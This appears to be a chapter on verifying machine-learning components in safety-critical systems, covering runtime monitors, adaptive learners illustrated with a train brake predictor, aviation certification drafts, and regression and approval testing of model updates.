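False alarms can reduce safety as well as waste time, because people switch off a monitor that annoys them. Hobbs and colleagues describe Auto GCAS, which pulls an F-16 fighter up when it is about to hit the ground. It contains no machine learning, and the unverified controller it guards against is a human pilot. In May 2016 it saved a student who had passed out in a turn. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. To find an acceptable moment to intervene, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. The researchers concluded that pilots would not consider an intervention a nuisance if it came with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

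An early false alarm can slow a simulated car so that it never meets the danger, so counting crashes with the monitor on isn't enough to test it. To avoid this problem, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, first recorded simulated drives without the monitor. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. They counted any earlier alert as a false alarm. Their monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the time steps. At ten steps per second, that is between two and six a minute, although several in a row may belong to the same event.

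Like the braking software, a monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for more frames, but the train covers the detector's 10-metre margin in 0.9 seconds. A monitor that needed 20 frames would take two seconds, more than twice the time available. Testers should measure the whole delay, from the first bad image to the moment the brakes act, on the final hardware.

The switch needs its own tests, because a good learned controller rarely takes the vehicle near its limits. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes a plan for a hypothetical flight test of a neural network that flies an aircraft in formation. Testers would simulate every scenario first, then replace the network with a scripted controller for some of the flights. The script can steer the aircraft towards the limit as often as the testers need.

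### Three monitors on runway images

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared three monitors on the task of finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there.

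The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits for a normal approach. The out-of-distribution monitor measured four properties of each image, such as brightness and saturation, and rejected images with extreme values. The third, called an out-of-model-scope monitor, recorded the range of the detector's internal values during correct detections and rejected images that produced values outside that range. In the table, the first three columns of figures are percentages of all test images. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the error rate among the images that the monitors accepted.

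| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Correct answers rejected | Error rate after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected 40.8% of all images and caught almost half of the errors, or 9.7 percentage points of the 20.2% error rate. Rejecting the same share of images at random would have caught 8.2 points, so an accepted answer was only slightly more reliable than an unmonitored one. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical use.

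The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is supposed to reject images from outside the ODD even when the detector is right. About a fifth of the test images were of this kind, probably a far larger share than on real approaches. The researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate the idea, and tested single images without measuring reaction time.

They then added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the images at three strengths. The out-of-distribution monitor now caught many more errors, though often by rejecting nearly every image, and with the strongest noise it rejected all of them. The most worrying result for the train came from medium "frosted" blur, probably the closest to an icy lens. The detector was wrong on 38.6% of these images, and the out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope monitors together caught less than a third of the errors. The ODD monitor could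 not help, because the aircraft's position had not changed.

### When the monitor and the component fail together

The main objection to monitors is that they may fail on the same inputs as the component. This is a particular concern for trained monitors like the one in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), which receives the same inputs as the component it monitors. The landing study supports the objection. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images. The out-of-model-scope monitor, which depends on the detector's internal values, caught only about one in 17 of these errors, while the out-of-distribution monitor, which doesn't use the detector, caught all of them.

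Giving the monitor a different sensor doesn't remove the problem either. Terrosi and colleagues paired a neural network that drove a simulated car with a monitor that used a laser scanner and conventional software. They tested the same monitor with five versions of the network from successive stages of training, in 2,400 scenarios each. In the easiest traffic, the second version crashed 0.50 times per kilometre without the monitor, and the fifth crashed 0.29 times. But the share of crashes that the monitor prevented fell from 76% to 57%, so the car with the monitor became no safer. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. The crashes that training eliminated were mostly ones that the monitor could have prevented.

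This was a very bad driver, and Terrosi and colleagues claim only that the effect can occur, not that it is common. Still, the result limits Hobbs and colleagues' claim that, with these designs, engineers needn't repeat the verification when the main controller changes. That claim holds for a switch proved safe against any command, but not for a monitor whose success rate comes from tests with one controller.

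There is also evidence that a monitor can catch errors the component cannot. Zimmermann (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compared an object detector's internal values with those of a separate, general-purpose vision model and rejected images on which the two diverged. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of people the detector found in the accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%, though it still missed about 15% of them.

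Independent checks are easier to build for objects with a fixed appearance. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) found them promising for railway signs, which engineers can define formally, and left checks for obstacles to future work. The monitor in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) rejects any detection it cannot confirm. This catches false alarms but not the detector's critical failure, a missed object, because a miss produces no detection to check. The same design includes a safety shield that can detect some misses from known information about the surroundings, but a recently fallen tree would not be on any map.

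The team therefore has to test the monitor on the detector's misses, which are rare. Suppose the detector misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the monitor has to catch 90% of those misses. By the zero-failure formula, the monitor must catch 29 misses in a row to show this with 95% confidence. Collecting 29 misses at random takes about 29,000 approaches, almost as many as the 30,000 needed to show directly that the detector and monitor together miss at most one obstacle in 10,000. A deliberate search finds misses with much less effort, but they may not be typical of the misses in service, and the team has to collect new ones whenever it retrains the detector.

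## Components that keep learning after release

All the tests described so far examine a frozen component. An adaptive component, such as an AI agent with a memory, keeps changing after release, so passengers travel with a different version from the one testers approved. How the two versions differ depends on what data the component has received since release, and in what order.

Suppose a learning component on the driverless train predicts how quickly the train will slow down, and the control unit uses that prediction to time the braking. If wet leaves cut the braking rate from 0.7 to 0.5 m/s², the train needs 123 metres to stop from 40 km/h instead of 88. With a frozen predictor set to 0.7 m/s², the train would start braking 35 metres too late. An adaptive predictor could measure how quickly the train actually slows and correct its prediction.

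The simplest such learner has a single parameter, the weight w. It predicts a braking rate of w × x, where x is the brake demand and 1 means full service braking. After measuring the true rate y, it updates the weight:

error = y − w × x

new w = w + η × error × x

The learning rate η sets the size of the corrections. With η = 0.5, x = 1 and a starting weight of 0.6, a stop on dry rails (0.7) followed by one on leaves (0.5) moves the weight to 0.65 and then to 0.575. The same two stops in the opposite order move it to 0.55 and then to 0.625. A weight of 0.575 predicts a braking distance of 107 metres, and a weight of 0.625 predicts 99. This 8-metre difference is most of the detector's 10-metre margin. Twenty different stops can occur in more than 10¹⁸ orders, which is too many to test.

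Continued learning also weakens statistical evidence from testing. If a railway runs 2,995 failure-free tests on a component that updates itself after each one, it has tested 2,995 versions once each. The result is evidence about the average failure rate of those versions, but the railway will put version 2,996 into service, and the calculation doesn't limit how much worse that version may be.

### A learner that passes every test and then diverges

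Suppose the component comes out of the leaf season with a weight of 0.5, and the rails are now dry, so the correct weight is 0.7. Substituting the error into the update rule shows how the gap between the two changes:

new gap = (1 − η × x²) × old gap

With η = 0.5 and x = 1, each update multiplies the gap by 0.5. An emergency brake might have a demand of x = 2.5 on the same scale. Each update then multiplies the gap by 1 − 0.5 × 2.5² = −2.125, so the correction overshoots and leaves a gap more than twice as large on the other side.

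| Update | Weight after service braking (x = 1) | Weight after emergency braking (x = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 0.650 | −0.203 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 2.619 |

After two updates of emergency braking, the component predicts that the brakes will speed the train up.

The learner becomes unstable only when x exceeds 2, so tests with demands up to 1 do not reveal the problem. In that range the factor stays between 0.5 and 1, so the weight moves smoothly towards the right value in every test, however many are run. A test team that covered every service-braking condition in the ODD but left out the emergency brake would have approved the learner.

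Whether a component keeps learning after release does not depend on how it was first trained. In reinforcement learning, a component learns by trial and error, with rewards for good results. AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of the University of York's assurance process, is for components trained this way. Developers can do all of this training in a simulator and then freeze the parameters, which leaves a fixed component that testers can examine like any other. The brake predictor, by contrast, learns from correct answers, as an ordinary image classifier does, but keeps changing in service.

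### From early theory to NASA's F-15

In *Towards the Verification and Validation of Online Learning Adaptive Systems* (2003), Mili, Cukic and colleagues argued that conventional testing and proof depend on assumptions that fail for systems that keep learning, because their behaviour in use also depends on what they have learned. They looked for properties that survive learning. If learning is monotonic, meaning each update preserves what the system already does correctly, claims established before release continue to hold. The brake predictor has a simple version of this property while x stays below 2, because the gap never grows, but loses it above 2.

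NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, which the agency flew on a modified F-15 fighter, motivated much of this research. The system was meant to keep an aircraft controllable after damage or a jammed control surface, when there is no time for engineers to retrain a component. In the second-generation system, a conventional controller flew the aircraft, and a neural network added corrections to its commands. The network learned in flight from the difference between the aircraft's actual response and the desired response computed from a reference model.

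The learning software ran on a separate processor, and the main flight computers limited the corrections it could make, so NASA did not have to rely on the network working correctly.

In one series of flights, the team froze a stabilator, one of the movable surfaces at the tail, to imitate a failure. Pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without the network's learning. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project with Adaptation to a Simulated Stabilator Failure* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that learning generally improved the aircraft's pitch response. In roll, however, it produced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's reactions reinforce each other.

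The roll result matters because the pilot also adapts, changing how they fly as the network changes how the aircraft responds. A test that measured only how well the network tracked its reference model could miss this interaction. These were research flights with a simulated failure. They show that NASA could fly an adaptive controller under close protection, but approving one for passenger aircraft would require much more evidence.

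### Testing the learning program

If the final parameters are unknown, testers can examine the program that produces them. Demougeot, Trouilhet and colleagues, in *Scenario-Based Testing of Online Learning Programs*, distinguish this from testing a model. A model test asks whether one trained version is good. A test of the learning program asks whether it builds good models from the data it might receive. They write the requirement as a rule:

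for every data sequence D within the intended scope, if P1(D) holds, then P2(M_D) must hold.

M_D is the model that the program builds from the data D, P1 is a property of the data, and P2 is a property that the model should have if P1 holds. One example in the paper is a robot that learns from example routes. If none of those routes uses a certain corridor (P1), the robot should not go through that corridor to get from A to B (P2).

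Each test is a scenario with learning steps followed by evaluation steps, although the two can alternate. For a learning step, the tester specifies a situation and the ideal response, so the program can learn without a person giving feedback each time. For an evaluation step, the tester specifies a situation and the conditions the output must meet.

Demougeot and colleagues applied this to a prototype that assembles small applications from nearby software components and learns which combinations the user likes. In one scenario, a user named Mary prefers to book meeting rooms by voice. The voice component disappears, and she accepts a text version instead. When the voice component returns, the program should offer it again. A tester can still score how close a wrong answer is. The program proposed "text, desk" instead of the expected "voice, desk", and the two pairs share one of three distinct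 components, a similarity of 1/3.

Cross-validation, the usual method of holding back part of the training data as a test set, measures how well a model predicts the held-back examples. It cannot replace such scenarios because it doesn't show whether a particular sequence of experience has the effect it should.

A program that learns by trial and error sometimes picks an unpromising option on purpose to find out whether it works, so a single wrong answer does not prove a defect. Testers can repeat the scenario to distinguish exploration from a defect. Suppose a sound program gives a wrong answer 10% of the time because it is exploring, while a defective one is wrong half the time. If the tester runs the scenario 20 times and allows up to five wrong answers, the sound program passes about 99% of the time and the defective one about 2%.

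For the brake predictor, P1 might be "ten stops on dry rails, including one emergency stop", and P2 "the weight is within 0.02 of the correct value". One such scenario could expose the fault that a million service-braking tests missed, but somebody has to think of including the emergency stop. Demougeot and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the sequences takes a lot of expertise, because data in use arrive in orders that nobody planned. Their program asks the user to accept or reject each proposal, so a bad one does little harm, whereas nobody reviews each update to a brake predictor.

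### Hostile and unusual sequences

An adaptive component learns from whatever feedback it receives in service, without anyone cleaning the data first. On wet leaves, for example, the wheels may slide, and a sensor that measures wheel speed then indicates that the train is slowing faster than it is. Suppose the true rate is 0.5 and the sensor gives 0.9 on four consecutive service-braking updates. The weight moves from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.875. The component then predicts that the train will stop from 40 km/h in 70 metres, when it needs 123.

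Checking individual readings might not help, because a braking rate of 0.9 is plausible on a good dry rail. The danger comes from a run of wrong readings, so testers should try whole sequences: a sensor that sticks at one value, feedback that is slightly wrong in the same direction for weeks, a sudden change in conditions, and thousands of nearly identical stops followed by something rare.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controlled only 1% of the messages a spam filter learned from could make the filter useless. The filter learned from the messages as intended and had no bug in the ordinary sense.

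The search methods used for critical failures also work here. In adaptive stress testing, the opponent would choose sensor errors instead of gusts of wind, and the score would measure how far the predicted braking distance falls short of the true one. Each run takes longer than with a frozen component because it has to include enough learning for the damage to build up. Each run must also start from the released parameters, so that nothing the component learned in earlier runs carries over.

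### Forgetting

A component can lose an old skill while learning a new one. In the brake predictor, each service-braking update halves the influence of everything learned before it. After ten dry stops, what the predictor learned about leaves has less than 0.1% of its original influence, so the predictor starts the next autumn with the same dangerous prediction as the year before.

Neural networks forget in a less obvious way, because many skills share the same parameters. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to other numbers, then largely lost that ability when it learned to add two. Similarly, an obstacle detector that kept learning through the summer could become worse at finding people in snow, and nobody would notice until winter.

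Testers can check for forgetting by keeping a fixed set of examples for every condition in the ODD. They test the component on these examples before and after each learning scenario and compare the results for each condition, because an overall average could hide forgetting in some conditions if performance improves in the common ones.

A common remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new ones. Replay works only if the component can represent both. If the brake predictor alternates between a dry stop and a stored leaf stop, its weight ends up swinging between about 0.57 and 0.63, values that are wrong for both kinds of rail. Separate weights for dry and leafy rails would solve this, but the component would then need a reliable way to detect which kind of rail it is on.

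Long use can also damage a component's ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of small image-recognition tasks (*Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, 2024). Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler model achieves. The decline was gradual, so a test that stopped after a few dozen tasks would have given little warning. If a component is supposed to learn for a year between inspections, at least some of its tests need to include a year's worth of updates.

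### Limiting how far the component can move

Another approach is to limit the consequences if the learner goes wrong. Suppose the train's software keeps the brake predictor's weight between 0.3 and 0.9. In the emergency-braking example, the weight no longer diverges, but it jumps from 0.5 to 0.9, then to 0.3, then back to 0.9. If the last update leaves it at 0.9, the component will start the next stop on dry rails by predicting a braking distance of 68 metres instead of 88.

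The limits therefore have to be tight enough for the train to be safe anywhere between them. A lower weight makes the train brake earlier, so with an upper limit of 0.7, the train can never brake later than it would with a predictor frozen at 0.7, whatever the component learns. Developers can test that frozen version by conventional means. The lower limit can be looser, because a weight that is too low mostly causes delays.

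Engineers can also limit how fast the weight changes. If it may move by at most 0.01 per stop, a few false readings do little damage, and a person or a monitor has time to detect a trend. But moving from 0.7 to 0.5 would take at least 20 stops, and the first leafy morning of the year might be over by then.

The effect of limiting how much parameters can change is easy to work out for one parameter but much harder for a million, because tiny changes can add up, as rounding errors can when engineers compress a network. Limits on the output are usually more practical. NASA's F-15 used them, and switching to a simpler, verified controller is a more drastic version of the same idea.

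### The assumptions in a stability proof

Sometimes engineers can prove that a learner will not diverge. A small change fixes the brake predictor:

new w = w + η × error / x

Dividing by x instead of multiplying by it makes the gap shrink by the factor 1 − η at every update, whatever the brake demand. With η = 0.5, the gap halves in an emergency stop just as it does in an ordinary one. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that measures the distance from the desired state and never increases. Here it can be the square of the gap, which falls to a quarter of its value each time. (Working versions of the rule also need protection against dividing by a very small x.)

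Unlike a test, this proof covers every sequence of brake demands. But it depends on several assumptions about the world:

- The braking rate really is proportional to the brake demand.
- The correct weight stays the same.
- The measurements are accurate.
- Each correction takes effect before the next measurement.

Engineers can relax some of these conditions and get a weaker guarantee. Suppose measurements at full service braking can be wrong by up to 0.05, and the correct weight can change by up to 0.02 between updates. The gap then eventually stays within 0.05 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.09 instead of shrinking to zero. This guarantee is useful only if the train is safe when a prediction is off by 0.09.

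Delay is more dangerous. If the component uses measurements that are three updates old, the same learning rate of 0.5 makes the weight swing back and forth by increasing amounts, because the component keeps correcting errors it has already corrected. To prevent this, the learning rate would have to be below about 0.44. A proof that assumed immediate feedback would still be mathematically correct, but the real component would diverge.

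In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs and colleagues (1985) found that adaptive controllers with stability proofs could become unstable when the machine being controlled had small, fast effects that the proofs left out, as real machines always do. Tests that accompany a proof should therefore concentrate on its assumptions, for example by adding delays and sensor errors until the learner fails. Running more scenarios in which all the assumptions hold would only confirm what the proof has already established.

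### Aviation's answer so far

Aviation has the most detailed rules in preparation, but they exclude adaptive components. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes a first issue limited to supervised offline learning, in which developers train the component on labelled examples before release and it does not learn in use. The committee says it ruled out online learning to reduce risk.

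The draft also caps how critical the component may be. Aviation grades equipment by the harm a failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) down through B, C and D. Air traffic systems use numbered scales on which 1 is the most critical. EASA's 2024 guidance sets slightly different caps.

| Most critical level admitted | Aircraft equipment | Air traffic software (SWAL scale) | Air traffic systems (AL scale) |
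|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983, seventh draft | C | 2 | 3 |
| EASA guidance, supervised learning | C | 3 | 4 |
| EASA guidance, unsupervised learning | D | 4 | 5 |

For air traffic control, the draft standard would allow components one level more critical than EASA initially accepts. A developer who followed only the standard could therefore build a component that EASA would not approve.

The standard is also late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. By that month, the planned date was the end of 2026, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical products. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

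A second issue of the standard will cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE plans a study, due by June 2027, of what the standard lacks for that method. Covering reinforcement learning would not by itself allow components that learn in flight, since developers can train a component by trial and error and then freeze the result. The same is true of Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's guidance, the June 2026 draft, which also adds reinforcement learning. Neither EASA's announcement of the draft nor its September 2026 summary of its AI work mentions learning in operation.

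Binding European rules are further off. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA's first formal proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. The public comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet responded to the comments.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats "learned" and "learning" AI as separate categories that need different assurance methods. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that the FAA's first approvals will concentrate on static models. Its example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who make the decision. The network is a level D function, and the company and the FAA have agreed how to show that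 it complies with the rules. If regulators are starting with a static network that only gives advice, an adaptive flight controller is probably a long way from approval.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also report the FAA's concern that the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a component and gives too little guidance on evaluating the finished one. A regulator can reasonably ask for both kinds of evidence about a frozen component. But an adaptive component keeps changing after release, so most of the evidence would have to come from the learning process and the limits around it, and the FAA's preference for evidence about the deployed model would be hard to satisfy.

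### Whether a component should keep learning

The argument for excluding components that keep learning is based on what regulators approve. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A component that changes itself doesn't stay in either category for long. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's warning that a system that keeps learning may perform worse as it adapts, and so weaken its original safety case.

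A hundred trains with adaptive brake predictors soon have a hundred different predictors, so a fault on one train is weaker evidence about the others. After an accident, investigators need the exact parameters from the moment of the failure, so every train has to record its updates.

Aviation also had a fatal accident involving an adaptive system long before modern machine learning. The X-15 rocket plane had a control system that adjusted the strength of its own corrections in flight. In November 1967, an X-15 went into a spin at high speed. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the control system had begun to oscillate, and the oscillation kept it from reducing the strength of its corrections as it should have. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. Several earlier problems on that flight also contributed, but the adaptive system failed in conditions far outside normal flight,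 where such a system is supposed to be most useful.

Adaptation can help because conditions change after a component is released, as brakes wear, sensors age and leaves fall. A frozen predictor set to 0.7 is wrong by 35 metres on the first morning with leaves on the track, and stays wrong until somebody replaces it. Developers can often collect the new data, retrain the component and release the result as a separate, tested version, which gives most of the benefit of learning with far fewer unknowns. This process takes too long for an aircraft that has just lost the use of a control surface. It also works poorly where every unit needs different settings, for example because each train's brakes wear at a different rate.

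Defenders of adaptation can also point out that forbidding it may move the problem elsewhere. If the brake predictor is not allowed to keep learning, the railway has to assume the worst braking rate all year or rely on drivers and dispatchers to report leaves on the track. Either may be acceptable, but a fair comparison would include the drawbacks and errors of each.

Whether a component should keep learning after release seems to depend mainly on how quickly its conditions change and how good its feedback is. The obstacle detector should stay frozen. When it misses a branch, nothing on the train supplies the right answer, so it would have to learn from its own outputs and could reinforce its mistakes. Its conditions also change slowly enough for developers to keep up by releasing new versions. The brake predictor is a much better candidate for continued learning because it has only one parameter,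 the train can measure the result of every stop, and an upper limit of 0.7 keeps it at least as cautious as the frozen version. The railway would still need a way to measure speed that does not depend on sliding wheels.

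## Retesting and approving updates

Offline retraining, in which developers freeze and test each new version before releasing it, is the usual compromise between a component that never changes and one that learns in service. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after release, medical device manufacturers, for example, generally lock their models after authorisation, and any later change needs controlled validation. By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning.

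Before each release, the team has to find out whether the new version meets its limits and whether it has lost any of the old one's abilities. A cautious railway would then release the new version in stages and keep the old one ready, so that it could switch back quickly.

### Better on average, with 200 new failures

Suppose both versions of the detector examine the same 10,000 images, each containing an obstacle. The old version finds 9,500 of the obstacles and the new one finds 9,600.

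| | New version finds it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version finds it | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old version misses it | 300 | 200 |

The update fixes 300 errors and introduces 200. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these new errors negative flips, and defines the negative flip rate as

NFR = (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases).

Here it is 200 / 10,000, or 2%, so half of the new version's 400 errors are ones the old version did not make. As with the compressed network, the railway can become more dangerous even though the score has risen, if those 200 errors include cases of people lying on the track. New errors also surprise staff, who may have learned to slow trains at a bend where the old version did badly. Nobody yet knows where the new one does badly.

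Negative flips, which are inputs the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, can occur even when the training data is good. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how they arise when developers train a different network design on the same data. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) examines them in networks that receive more training data. Some flips come from chance alone, and testers can measure these by retraining the old version with a new random seed and counting the negative flips between the two copies. If an update causes far more flips than that, chance alone doesn't explain them.

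Software engineers look for such losses with regression testing, repeating earlier tests after every change. For the detector, the team could keep a short list of scenes in which no flip is acceptable, such as a person 60 metres ahead in daylight, and set a maximum flip rate for every other condition. Passing the listed scenes adds nothing to the statistical evidence, because the developers already know them.

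An update can also make correct answers more fragile. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training* describes inputs that both the old and new versions classify correctly, but that only the new version gets wrong after a small deliberate change. The team therefore also has to repeat the stability and robustness tests.

### Reducing negative flips

The simplest remedy is to keep both versions running. If the train treats an obstacle as present whenever either version reports one, it still detects every obstacle that the old version found, and misses only the 200 obstacles (2%) that both versions miss. However, if each version raises false alarms in 1% of empty frames, the pair could raise them in up to 2%. The train's computer also has to run two networks.

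*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reviews other methods. In distillation, developers train the new network to imitate the old one's outputs as well as to match the labels. In a stricter version, they look for the best network whose flip rate is zero or below a fixed maximum. A maximum of 0.5% would allow 50 flips in the example instead of 200. In practice, researchers relax this constraint by adding a distillation term to ordinary training, so the team still has to count the flips afterwards.

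Ensembles combine the answers of several networks, which reduces the part of the flip rate that comes from chance. Suppose every newly trained network has a 70% chance of getting a certain difficult image right. The chance that the old network is right and the new one wrong is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. If each version is instead a majority vote of five such networks, its chance of being right rises to 84%, and the chance of a flip falls to 14%, or to 7% with eleven networks. These figures assume that the networks err independently, but real networks trained on the same images usually don't.

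*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) finds that a common update procedure, training the same pretrained network as before on the old and new data together, causes many negative flips. These are inputs that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. To reduce them, the paper examines mixing the parameters of the two versions. With equal shares, a parameter of 0.20 in the old version and 0.40 in the new one becomes 0.30. The mixture needs no more computing power in service than a single network, but the team has to test it as a third version because the test results for the other two don't apply to it.

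All these methods make the new version behave more like the old one, so they may also preserve some of its mistakes. A team replacing a detector because it misses people at dusk should not train the replacement to imitate it at dusk.

### The cost of starting afresh

Each new version of the detector needs new evidence. If a railway updates the detector every week and runs the 2,995 failure-free tests calculated earlier for each version, it needs 155,740 tests a year. At 20 staged approaches a day, testing one version takes five months, so testing a year's updates would take 21 years.

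Even this leaves a 5% risk of a wrong approval at each update. Dividing that 5% across the year's 52 updates, as is done for repeated attempts, raises the requirement to 6,944 tests per version, or 361,088 for the year. Most railways would do better to collect their changes and release a version every few months.

Reusing one test set requires far fewer tests, but the developers learn something from each result. If the testers report only "approved" or "not approved", the developers might propose either of two second updates, depending on the first result, then any of four third updates, and so on. Over 52 weeks there are 2⁵² − 1 possible versions, and the testers can protect against all of them by dividing the 5% by that number. (A team that stops at its first approval needs only the milder correction described earlier, because it can receive only one sequence of refusals.) The number of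 tests needed grows with the logarithm of the number of versions, so a single set of about 39,000 is enough for the year.

The drawback is that good detectors will often fail the test requirement. A detector that misses 1 obstacle in 10,000, one-tenth of the allowed rate, has a 50% chance of completing 6,944 tests without a miss and a 2% chance of completing 39,000.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), several of whom work at the FDA, looked for less wasteful ways to correct for test-set reuse. They first simulated a developer who tried to exploit a test set of 100 cases over 50 updates. The developer started from the best possible model, so every update made it worse. With no correction for reuse, the testers approved at least one worse model in 75% of the simulations, against a target of 10%. The testers concluded that the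 model's score had risen by at least 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected procedures kept to the 10% target.

The improved procedures give each test a share of the permitted risk, and when the testers approve an update, they pass that test's share on to later tests. This is legitimate because the aim is to limit the chance of making at least one wrong approval. A correct approval uses up none of this risk, and once a wrong approval has happened, another one doesn't add to the chance of having made at least one.

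In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and 15 tests, the developer mostly proposed real improvements. The standard correction led to two approvals on average, and recycling led to 4.5. Allowing for the similarity between successive versions raised the average to 5, and having the developer also describe an update procedure in advance raised it to 5.5. The final model scored 0.80 with the last method and 0.75 with the standard correction. The methods ranked the same way on hospital data for predicting dangerously low blood pressure, though the differences were smaller.

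A reused test set also becomes outdated. If it contains no pictures from the camera the railway installed last spring, testing on it will not measure how well the component works with that camera, even with a valid correction for reuse.

### When earlier evidence still counts

Test results carry over completely if the new version gives exactly the same outputs, for example after a change to the program that stores its log files. They also carry over if somebody proves that no output can change enough to matter, as in the earlier example of a compressed network. A retrained version is unlikely to meet either condition.

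The team can still use old results to reduce labelling. Suppose the 10,000 cases are unlabelled lung scans, and each version of a diagnostic tool answers only "diseased" or "healthy". The versions disagree on 500 scans, so doctors need to examine only those, or one scan in twenty. They find 300 fixes and 200 negative flips. If the old version had an error rate of 5% on the same mix of patients, the new version's rate is 5% − 3% + 2% = 4%. Any mistake in the 5% figure carries over to the 4% figure, so the original test has to be recent and representative.

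Earlier evidence can also support a prior in conservative Bayesian inference. In the earlier example, an assessor who was 90% sure that a detector was very good needed only 830 failure-free tests. That would reduce the weekly programme from 155,740 tests a year to 43,160. But the assessor has to justify the 90% again for each version, and the old version's record is weak support after retraining.

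Evidence about other parts of the system usually remains valid, since retraining a detector doesn't change the brakes, unless those parts depend on the component's outputs. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another monitors patients afterwards, using more sensitive alarms for those rated high-risk. Recalibrating the first system on newer data makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The same risk score now describes a different group of people, so the unchanged alarms may work less well. On the train, the rule that braking software should wait for three detections might suit the old detector's false alarms but not the new one's, so the team has to repeat the closed-loop tests even if the new detector is better on every image.

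### Ten small steps down

A team rarely proves that an update is at least as good as the last version, because tests cannot detect very small differences. Approval rules therefore allow a margin by which the update may be worse. If two versions are equally accurate, but one is right and the other wrong on one in twenty cases, the team needs about 5,400 cases for an even chance of showing that the new version is at most 0.5 percentage points worse. It needs about 135,000 for the same chance of showing that the new version is at most 0.1 points worse.

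If each update is allowed to be up to 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the version before it, ten updates can lower accuracy from 95% to 90% without any of them exceeding the margin. Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep, and it can occur when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated successive updates to diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears. An update was acceptable if it was at most 5 percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one. Each update by the simulated manufacturer made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better. The measures swapped roles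 with each update, so every two updates lowered both. The table shows averages over 50 simulations, and its counts of approved versions include the original.

| Approval rule | Versions approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 1.0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Compare with the original version | 2.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
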